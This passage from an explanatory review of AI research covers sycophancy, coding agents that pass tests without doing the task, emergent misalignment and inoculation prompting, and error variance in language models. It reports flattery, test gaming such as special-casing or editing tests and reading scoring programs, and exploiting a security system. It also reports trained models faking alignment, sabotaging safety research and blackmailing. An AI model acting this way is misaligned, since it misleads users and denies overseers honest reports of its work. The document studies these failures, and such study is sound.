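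In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection of ratings, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in a third. Because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, they also judged whether each user's claim was valid, and found that the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the results differed between collections. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

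These results weaken the idea that people simply like being flattered, but training on harmless preferences could still make a chatbot sycophantic. If most users in the comparisons are correct, agreeing with them and being accurate usually earn the same reward, just as running to the right and reaching the coin did in CoinRun. A chatbot that learned to agree would do well until a user was mistaken, and its sycophancy would be goal misgeneralisation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar possibility, but they didn't train a model on the ratings to test it.

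Reward models seem to favour agreement in a minority of cases. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions in which the user made a mistaken suggestion. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as their theory predicts. Even so, a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on such a reward was more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

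Some developers use a language model instead of human raters to mark replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. A small model trained with these guides agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for guides that favoured the opposite values. The difference is small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values, whereas it went in both directions for 20 values picked at random.

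### How common sycophancy is now

Sycophancy persisted after the GPT-4o update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested gave users more considerations for their view than against it, and that this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

How often an assistant agrees inappropriately depends heavily on the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 3,298 messages designed to invite sycophancy to 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

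In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with and without instructions to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was 59.6 per cent without the instructions and 81.9 per cent with them. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants found the version told to be accurate less respectful and less satisfying. They rated versions told to be sycophantic no higher than the ordinary one. A developer who relied on these ratings would reject the more accurate version, but would have no reason to make the ordinary one more flattering.

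### An agent with a false picture of its users

All these explanations put the fault in the reward or in how the model generalised from it. Xu and colleagues put it in what the model can believe, as a case of world-model misspecification. An agent in their theory, which they adapt from economics, has:

- a set of actions, here agreeing with a mistaken user or correcting the mistake;
- feedback on each action, here 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise;
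- a utility, which represents what the agent wants and here equals the feedback;
- a set of possible world models, each of which gives a probability of approval for each action.

The agent doesn't know the real probabilities of approval. It adopts the world model that best fits its experience, the one with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real probabilities, averaged over the actions it takes. It then chooses its *best response*, the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. This action produces new experience, and the agent revises its beliefs again.

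A set of actions is *self-justifying* if each action in it is a best response to some belief that best fits the experience of taking actions from that set. An action is *Berk-Nash rationalizable* if it belongs to at least one self-justifying set, and it is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it forms one by itself. To find all the rationalizable actions, a theorist starts with every possible action, removes those that are not a best response to any such belief, and repeats this with the remaining actions until no more can be removed. If an agent's beliefs settle on the best-fitting models and its choices become optimal given those beliefs, any action it keeps returning to is rationalizable.

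The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that requiring correct beliefs turns this equilibrium into the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by acting differently. The theory therefore adds something to Nash equilibrium only when the agent's world models are wrong.

### How agreeing can confirm itself

In Xu and colleagues' main example, the agent can't represent agreement and accuracy as separate things that users might like. It assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. Let s be the share of the time the agent agrees, and let a and c be the real probabilities of approval for agreeing and correcting. The best-fitting value of θ is then

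θ* = s a + (1 − s)(1 − c).

The agent agrees if θ* is above 0.5 and corrects if it is below.

Suppose users approve of 60 per cent of agreeing replies and 80 per cent of corrections. An agent that always agrees finds that θ* is 0.6. It concludes that only 40 per cent of its corrections would win approval, so it continues to agree. An agent that always corrects finds that θ* is 0.2 and continues to correct. Both actions are equilibria, and the agent's history determines which one it settles on.

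Trying corrections doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent corrects users one time in five. It sees 80 per cent of its corrections win approval, but θ* is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.52, so it still prefers to agree. It has the evidence it needs but can't represent it, because none of its world models allows both actions to be popular. The best-fitting model would favour correcting only if the agent corrected users more than a quarter of the time.

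If users are hard to please, the agent can't settle on either agreeing or correcting. Suppose they approve of 30 per cent of agreeing replies and 40 per cent of corrections. After a period of agreeing, θ* is 0.3, so correcting looks better, but after a period of correcting, θ* is 0.6, so agreeing looks better. Neither action is an equilibrium alone, but together they form a self-justifying set. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* cites a 1991 paper by Nyarko on such cycles in learning from wrong models.

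| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | What this agent does | What a fully informed agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 30% | 70% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 60% | 80% | Either, depending on its history | Corrects |
| 30% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Corrects |

A fully informed agent corrects users whenever users approve of corrections more often than agreement. Xu and colleagues prove that correcting is the only rationalizable action for their agent if users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. They apply the same mathematics to invented answers, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement.

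### Tests on six model families

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. A simulated user asked questions such as whether the Earth is flat, and always held the wrong view. The model chose AGREE or CORRECT, and each choice had its own probability of earning a score of 1. The researchers tried 100 combinations of these two probabilities, with ten runs of 50 exchanges for each. The model received a record of its last ten exchanges, and the researchers analyzed its choices in the last fifth of each run.

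The results matched the four rows of the table. The typical rate of agreement was close to zero when only corrections were likely to score, and the models agreed nearly all the time when only agreement was likely to score. The rate varied widely between runs when both usually scored, and the models switched most often when both usually failed.

A learner without a false model of its users could produce much the same pattern. Suppose it keeps a separate estimate for each action, stores only the last ten exchanges and gives any action not among them an even chance of scoring. If six of its last ten agreeing replies scored, it will keep agreeing, because 60 per cent is better than 50, but if only three scored, it will switch. The boundary is again at 50 per cent, although this learner can represent a world in which users like both agreement and accuracy.

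A longer record would separate the two kinds of learner. An experimenter could show a model 80 agreeing replies, 48 of which scored, and 20 corrections, 16 of which scored. A learner with separate estimates should correct the user, because corrections scored 80 per cent of the time and agreeing replies 60 per cent. Xu and colleagues' agent should agree with the user, because θ* is 0.52.

The other experiment concerned deception. A model could act honestly for a guaranteed 10 points or try to exploit a security system, which earned 100 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if the system caught it. Exploiting the system earns more on average than acting honestly if the chance of being caught is below 45 per cent. One prompt told the model that the risk was under 10 per cent, another that it was over 90 per cent, and a third told it to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between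 10 and 60 per cent. With the first prompt, the model exploited the system almost every time, even when it was nearly certain to be caught. With the second, it almost never did, even when there was no risk, and with the third, the rate fell in between.

Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on a model's prior beliefs than on the real risks, and that developers should build models that can't form dangerous beliefs. But the first prompt also told the model that it rarely updated its estimate, even after failures. The experiment therefore shows that models can act as an agent that ignores evidence, but not that they ignore evidence without being told to.

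### What the theory takes for granted

The theorist gave the agent in the theory a utility for approval, and the prompt in the agreement experiment likewise told each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score". The results therefore can't show that chatbots want approval in ordinary use. If a chatbot does want approval, agreeing with a mistaken user may be rational by the own-aim standard. But its belief that users dislike corrections would still be false, and so faulty by the kind standard.

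The false belief is also not needed to explain agreement when agreement really is more popular, as in the first row of the table, because a fully informed agent that wanted approval would agree too. The users who tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it, so a skewed reward may be enough to explain that case. Cases where corrections get a higher reward and the model agrees anyway would be better evidence for the theory. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured a higher average reward for corrections on most questions, so there should be plenty of cases to examine.

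The agent in the theory also never stops learning from the results of its own actions, unlike a chatbot with frozen parameters. Xu and colleagues kept parameters frozen in their experiments too, and the only learning came from the record of scores in the prompt, which an ordinary conversation doesn't contain. A user's thanks or complaints might replace the scores in a long conversation, but that needs separate testing.

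Parameters do change during training, but often not in the way the theory describes. The method that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used generates several replies to the same message and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If 80 per cent of corrections and 60 per cent of agreeing replies win approval, this method will tend to favour corrections, as long as the model produces some. It compares the scores directly, so it doesn't need a world model, which could be wrong.

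The theory can also justify almost any behaviour if the theorist is free to choose the agent's world models. Suppose users approve of 70 per cent of corrections and 30 per cent of agreeing replies, but the agent's world models exclude any θ below 0.6. The agent will agree with users forever. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits any goal if the observer can choose the agent's biases. Freedom to choose the agent's beliefs causes a similar problem. Using the theory to explain a real chatbot's behaviour therefore requires independent evidence of what the chatbot can represent.

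### A false belief or a goal of approval

Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a model that single-mindedly pursues approval. Both definitions assume that a chatbot that agrees with mistaken users is aiming at approval, but this is an open question. It might instead aim to help and wrongly think that users want agreement. Or it might put too much trust in what users tell it, and so hold a false belief about the subject under discussion. These three explanations predict different behaviour, at least for a chatbot that understands its situation and acts on that understanding.

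| Situation | Aims at approval | Thinks users want agreement | Trusts users too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a fact-checker will see the answer | Corrects | Corrects | Agrees |
| A textbook contradicts the user | Sides with the user | Sides with the user | Sides with the textbook |
| The user wants to be corrected but will give a correction a bad rating | Agrees | Corrects | Agrees |

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran versions of the first two tests on four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They used multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that favoured a wrong answer. The claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount whether the apparent reader was the user or only a fact-checker. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models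 that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

Both results suggest that the models give too much weight to the user's claim. However, in both versions of the first test, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told the models that only correctness would count, which may have removed a tendency to seek approval that affects ordinary conversations.

Evidence from inside two smaller models leads to the same conclusion. The researchers found 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that supported agreement with mistaken users, and set them to zero. The models then agreed less with mistaken users, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched for the parameters that supported accepting reliable sources, about a third of those they found were among the original 1,000.

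A model that rarely adopts users' suggestions may be rejecting them whether or not they are right. In a test where half the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. When the source was described as reliable, they adopted 27 and 98 per cent. By the intended standard, Opus 5 was better than Sonnet 5 at resisting bad advice but worse at taking good advice.

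Too much trust in users' claims doesn't fully explain why models agree with mistaken users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14.0 per cent from those who seemed most open to it. A user's resistance to disagreement doesn't make their claim more likely to be true, though such users may also have sounded more certain. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that agreement on facts shares a mechanism with flattery or with excessive support for users' personal judgments.

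The user who asked GPT-4o to celebrate hunger wasn't disputing a fact, so we can learn little about that case from the evidence about trust. The last test in the table would be more useful. Researchers could tell a chatbot that a user wants honest criticism of a plan but always gives critics a thumbs-down, and check separately that the chatbot understood both facts. A chatbot that aims at approval should then praise the plan, while one that had only misjudged what users want should criticise it.

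## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A developer who wants a working program but checks only whether it passes its tests is like the user who wants honest criticism but gives every critic a thumbs-down. A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose a shop charges £1 per delivery plus £2 a kilogram, but its program miscalculates the price. A test checks that a 3-kilogram parcel costs £7. The shop asks a *coding agent*, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, to fix the program. The agent can correct the formula. It can also add a line that returns 7 whenever the weight is 3, or edit the test to accept the wrong price. The test passes in all three cases, but only the corrected formula gives the right price for a 4-kilogram parcel.

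Developers train coding agents largely by reinforcement learning on jobs like this, with a reward for passing the tests. Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) that this method scales well because nobody has to judge the work. If the tests don't detect a special case written just to pass them, it earns the same reward as a real repair, so it meets the training standard and fails the intended one. The racing-game agent also met its training standard and failed the intended one, but it had no knowledge of what its designers wanted, whereas a coding agent can often say what the user wanted.

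### What o3 said about its shortcuts

METR is an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. One task called for a fast program to do a numerical calculation, but o3 wrote a program that looked up the answer the scoring software had already worked out. METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" in all ten attempts.

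o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. In HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more in RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, although the tasks may also have been harder.

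On one METR task, telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. METR tried each instruction 20 times, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as research with real consequences, though METR thinks the pretence was probably obvious. People who did METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. They also rarely used easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

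On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so the ten answers here don't just reflect a tendency to answer "no" to any question of this kind. But o3 gave them after the event, and a person who spots a mistake when asked to check may not have noticed it at the time. The reasoning o3 wrote before acting is better evidence. OpenAI searched o3's reasoning on METR's past tasks using a program METR had designed to detect cheating. In the flagged cases, METR found that o3's reasoning discussed the shortcut in much the same way as its output did.

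### Tests that no honest program can pass

METR had to judge case by case what counted as cheating. In one task, agents often tried to read answers that they wrongly assumed were stored on the machine, and METR counted this as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided most such judgments by making the tasks impossible. It took 103 programming puzzles and 349 repairs to real software, and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written description. In the *one-off* version, a single test expects a wrong result, such as 5 where the description implies 4. In the *conflicting* version, the original test remains alongside the altered one, so the same input has to give both 4 and 5. The instructions told the models to follow the description, and to stop and report any faulty tests, so a model could pass only by disobeying them.

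GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off repairs and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the conflicting repairs, o3 passed 49 per cent, and all eight models averaged 38 per cent. The models cheated much less on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions.

Those figures come from the strictest of several prompts. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time when asked to implement the description and pass all the tests, but only 1 per cent of the time with the strictest prompt. For o3, the rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Both models still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the prompt left out the request to pass all the tests. Wording mattered less for the repairs, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54 to 66 per cent and Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55 per cent.

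Zhong and colleagues also gave the models a phrase they could use to end the task at once and flag it for a human. On the conflicting repairs, the rate at which GPT-5 passed the tests without doing the task fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

### Measurements from 2026

Models also do this outside programming. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the checking program tests only the answers' format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and invented a summary of the missing article. Every leading model tested exploited at least some of these opportunities in most of the settings.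 Grok 4 did so most often, and Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four openly available models with versions given further reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The further training raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. All four models had trained on mathematics and coding problems, so exploitation increased most in the settings closest to their training.

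In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests checked the features in combination. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised answers in place of a compiler.

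Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but an agent can have one without trying to cheat. An agent that honestly builds a database in which sorting and searching work separately but fail together has the same gap as one that memorised the answers. Weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, which suggests that lack of skill accounts for part of the gap. In *ImpossibleBench*, where the tests cannot be passed honestly, more capable models generally cheated more.

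In November 2026, Gui reported on 20 hard repairs to three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system. Agents typically began with an honest attempt. When it stalled, every model except Claude Opus 4.8 started searching the machine for the repair that the project's own programmers had later written, although Gui had removed every copy. These searches were most common on the hardest tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on versions of easy tasks with tests that were impossible to pass honestly. The two results are compatible because an agent that can do a repair has no need to look for someone else's, but when the tests are impossible, understanding the program quickly makes it easier to find a way around them.

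Whether Gui's agents did anything wrong depends on whose aim counts. A company that wants a bug fixed should be happy if its agent finds and copies the official fix, but an examiner can't learn from a copied fix whether the agent can repair software itself.

### Four explanations

When o3 said that its plan went against the user's intention, it can't have been acting on a false belief about what the user wanted, unless it failed to use what it knew. But o3 could have known the user's aim without sharing it, as a burglar knows what a householder wants. To judge whether o3 was irrational by its own standard, we need to know whether it shared that aim.

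If o3 cheated against its own considered judgment, this may be a case of what philosophers call weakness of will. A smoker who has decided that it would be better to stop, and lights another cigarette, is irrational by the standard of their own aims. METR reports that models say they would never cheat because their training made them safe. This sounds like a considered judgment, but training may just have taught them to say it. Weakness of will also requires temptation, so o3 would need to be pulled towards the shortcut as strongly as the smoker is pulled towards nicotine.

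A goal of passing the tests could be that something, or it could be all that o3 wants. If it is all o3 wants, the shortcut is rational, as tipping out was for the robot that wanted to collect litres. But an agent with this goal shouldn't give up a passing result because someone offers it a way to stop, and GPT-5 and o3 mostly did. Someone defending this explanation can reply that the agent wants a high mark and takes the offer as information about how its work will be marked. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested something close to this by telling models that the grader would give the most points to a particular wrong answer. This was among the settings where models exploited the scoring most, but a model might reasonably take the announcement as a hint about which answer the user wanted.

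Gui prefers to call the behaviour a learned shortcut. On this account, the models trained on tasks where the answer was available and kept looking for it after that stopped working. METR also notes that o3 got no reward for its scores on METR's tasks, so the cheating must have carried over from training. The large increase in the coding settings fits this account too. If the habit is a simple reflex, though, longer reasoning should suppress it. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested with both short and long reasoning exploited the settings more with long reasoning, though the difference was often small. But the two Claude models did so at least as often with no reasoning at all. A habit can also shape the plans an agent considers, and an agent with that kind of habit would write out its shortcut in full, as o3 did.

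The remaining possibility is that the request was ambiguous and the agent read it reasonably. Tests are partly a description of what the user wants the program to do. When one test disagrees with the written description, the test may be more recent, and a sensible programmer might follow it. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission for something nobody had meant to allow. But when two tests require different results from the same input, no program the user could want would pass both. GPT-5 cheated less on the conflicting repairs than on the one-off ones. That would be expected if some of its one-off passes were honest misreadings, but conflicting tests are also harder to pass.

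Ambiguous instructions are a good explanation for GPT-5's behaviour on the puzzles, where clearer wording nearly eliminated the cheating, but not for the cases in which o3 itself said that the user wouldn't want what it had done. The remaining explanations for those cases are a goal or a habit, either of which could exist with or without a conflicting judgment, and METR's results can't distinguish between them. An experimenter could try to do so by telling the agent, truthfully, that the tests don't affect its mark and that a person will read the program. An agent that wants a high mark should then write a proper program, while one acting from habit should keep writing special cases for the tests.

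### Saying that hacking is acceptable

All four explanations concern models that have finished training. In work published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what a model learns while it is learning to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the main results. The models were trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating, and they learned to do so. They also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share their developers' aims and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call such a spread from one narrow fault to many others *emergent misalignment*.

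Telling the models in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*, largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. The models still hacked and received the same reward for it. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), preventing the hacking also worked, as did adding varied safety training.

So the training signal doesn't determine by itself what a model learns. The simplest form of reinforcement learning shows where the prompt comes in. If the model responds to prompt x with output y and receives reward r, the update is

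θ ← θ + η r ∇ ln π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y in response to x. The same output with the same reward therefore changes the parameters differently when the prompt is different. What the developers want appears nowhere in the formula. It can affect learning only through the reward or through text that the model reads, and that text needn't be true. Anthropic didn't want models that cheat, but a prompt saying that cheating was fine produced better ones. What enters into learning is the stated aim, whether or not anyone holds it.

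Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, using impossible puzzles like those Zhong and colleagues devised. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including how often the model blackmailed someone or framed a colleague in invented scenarios. Five runs without a prompt approving of hacking scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with that prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

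Another replication, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, was less successful. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that four openly available models learned to hack consistently, but the wider misbehaviour was patchy. In a comparison of six prompts on a model with 7 billion parameters, the highest rates of misbehaviour on two of the tests came with inoculation prompts. Each prompt had only one training run, so the differences may be due to chance. The effect occurs in some models, but nobody knows how general it is.

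### Learning which character to play

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the idea that a language model learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. In this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If an example shows the Assistant cheating on a test, the Assistant is more likely to be a character who cheats, and such characters in books and on the internet tend to have other vices. If the prompt allowed cheating, the same act is only weak evidence about the character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

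Bayes' rule shows how much difference permission could make. Suppose the Assistant is either honest, with a probability of 95 per cent, or a cheat. Without permission, the honest character would hack a test 2 per cent of the time and the cheat 80 per cent. After one hack, the probability that the Assistant is a cheat is

(0.05 × 0.80)/(0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.68.

If permission raises the honest character's rate to 75 per cent, the answer is 5 per cent, hardly any change. But the remaining difference between 75 and 80 per cent could add up. After 50 hacks, each counted as separate evidence, the probability reaches 57 per cent. To protect a model through a long training run, the prompt would have to make an honest character almost exactly as likely to hack as a cheat is.

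Training isn't really the same as applying Bayes' rule, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to equate them. In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, apparently one of the researchers who developed the technique suggests a simpler mechanism with the same result. The prompt makes the model behave worse than the examples it is about to learn from, so training creates no pressure to strengthen the hacking character. When the model chooses between two replies, an update pushes it toward the rewarded one in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that reply's probability before the update. A hack with a probability of 0.1 gets a push proportional to 0.9, while one that the prompt has already raised to 0.95 gets a push proportional to only 0.05.

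Jose and Stastny ran another experiment whose result does not fit the persona model well. They first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents, rather than putting permission in the prompt. The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find faults. The model seemed to accept this view, as it described hacking favourably, maintained its position when challenged and approved of its own hacks. When it then learned to hack, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

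The persona model seems to predict the opposite. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model read many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and then answered in German when told that it was Pangolin. By the same reasoning, reading that good assistants may hack should have weakened the link between hacking and misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened it instead. The documents did create a new link. When models had read documents that associated reward hacking with judging actions by their results, those that learned to hack judged actions this way more often in their answers to moral questions. A defender of the persona model can therefore say that a few hundred million words of invented text can't outweigh everything else the language model has read about cheats. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory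 harder to test because it could explain away almost any failed prediction.

The experiment also weakens models' statements as evidence. If the model had sincerely approved of hacking, it should have had nothing to hide or resent when it hacked. Its approval appears to have been shallow, and o3's statements that its plans went against the user's intention might be shallow too.

### Misbehaviour that waits for its prompt

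Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, propose a less psychological explanation. A model can learn to associate a behaviour with particular features of the prompt. If the same sentence about hacking appears throughout training and is then removed for testing, the misbehaviour may disappear with it, whatever the sentence said. They found that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can have this effect. When they varied the wording of the training prompt, the traits it was meant to suppress appeared more often in testing, as expected if part of the benefit came from repeating the same wording.

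The two accounts make different predictions about a model that learns two habits at once. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with a prompt saying that it always speaks Spanish. Tested without the prompt, it replied in English and in capitals. If the model had tied everything it learned to the prompt, the capitals should have disappeared too, so the meaning of the prompt evidently mattered. But Riché and Warncke found that the habit the prompt doesn't mention can also weaken, so some of the effect comes from the change of prompt.

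Evidence from larger experiments is divided in the same way. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three models. They worked better than placebo prompts, which don't call for the bad behaviour. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, which wouldn't be expected if the training had only made the misbehaviour depend on that prompt. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that after such training, a sentence that resembles the inoculation prompt can set off misbehaviour even if it means the opposite, which suggests that the model hasn't just learned to misbehave when told to.

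Both mechanisms are probably at work. The stated aim changes what the model learns, but some of the misbehaviour that seems to have disappeared is still there and doesn't show up in tests that lack the words that trigger it.

### The character and the network

If the persona model is right, the own-aim standard applies to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to a language model but sensible to attribute them to a character it plays, as readers do with characters in a novel. An Assistant that has become a cheat acts rationally when it special-cases a test, but one that cares about the user and knows the user wants a working program is weak-willed if it does the same. Fiction has plenty of weak-willed characters for the network to imitate. The network itself would be neither rational nor irrational, just as a printing press is neither when it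 prints *Hamlet*.

This works only if all the goals belong to the character, and Marks and colleagues aren't sure that they do. At one extreme, the network might have alien goals and play the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other, it might be like an operating system, which runs a character without wanting anything. They also describe a possibility in between, a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep users talking, and it learns to change character whenever a user seems bored. None of the characters has to want the user to stay, and each might be answering honestly. The system as a whole would still be pursuing the user's attention, and we would miss this if we judged each reply by the aims of the character that gave it.

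## Models whose errors change from one run to the next

An erratic chatbot might be changing character in order to keep users talking, or it might have no aim at all. Running the system many times on the same task may help distinguish these cases, since a system with a settled but unwanted aim should tend to fail in the same way each time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this idea to language models. They divide a model's error into *bias*, the mistake it makes on average, and *variance*, how much its answers differ between runs. They compare failures mostly due to bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures mostly due to variance to industrial accidents.

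### Two models that are always wrong

To calculate the two parts for a multiple-choice question, write the right answer as a list y, with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others. Let f be the model's answer on one run, written the same way, and let f̄ be the average of f over many runs. Then

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f̄ − f‖²,

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares and E means the average over runs. The left side is the error, and the two terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. The *error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

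error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

with each part added up over all the questions in a test.

Suppose the right answer is A. One model always answers B, while another answers B, C and D equally often. Both are wrong on every run, so both have an error of 2.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers B, C or D at random | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

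The second model scores only 0.33 because it never chooses A, which is a systematic mistake. For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues use a version of the formula with logarithms instead of squares, which would give this model a score of about 0.63.

### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, with at least 30 runs for most questions. The tasks included GPQA, software repairs in SWE-bench, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and questions about safety. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run, but the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

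The clearest result is that the more a model reasoned about a question, or the more actions it took on a task, the larger the share of its error that came from variance (its error-incoherence). Models generally reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

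Averaging several answers to the same question worked better. It divided the variance by the number of answers averaged and left the bias unchanged. For the model that scatters over B, C and D, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.67 to 0.17 but bring the model no closer to choosing A.

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easy MMLU questions, and the same or slightly higher on the hardest. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence also rose with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the right target sooner than how to reach it reliably. The researchers also cite a survey in which five people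 ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, but the rankings are subjective and come from very few people.

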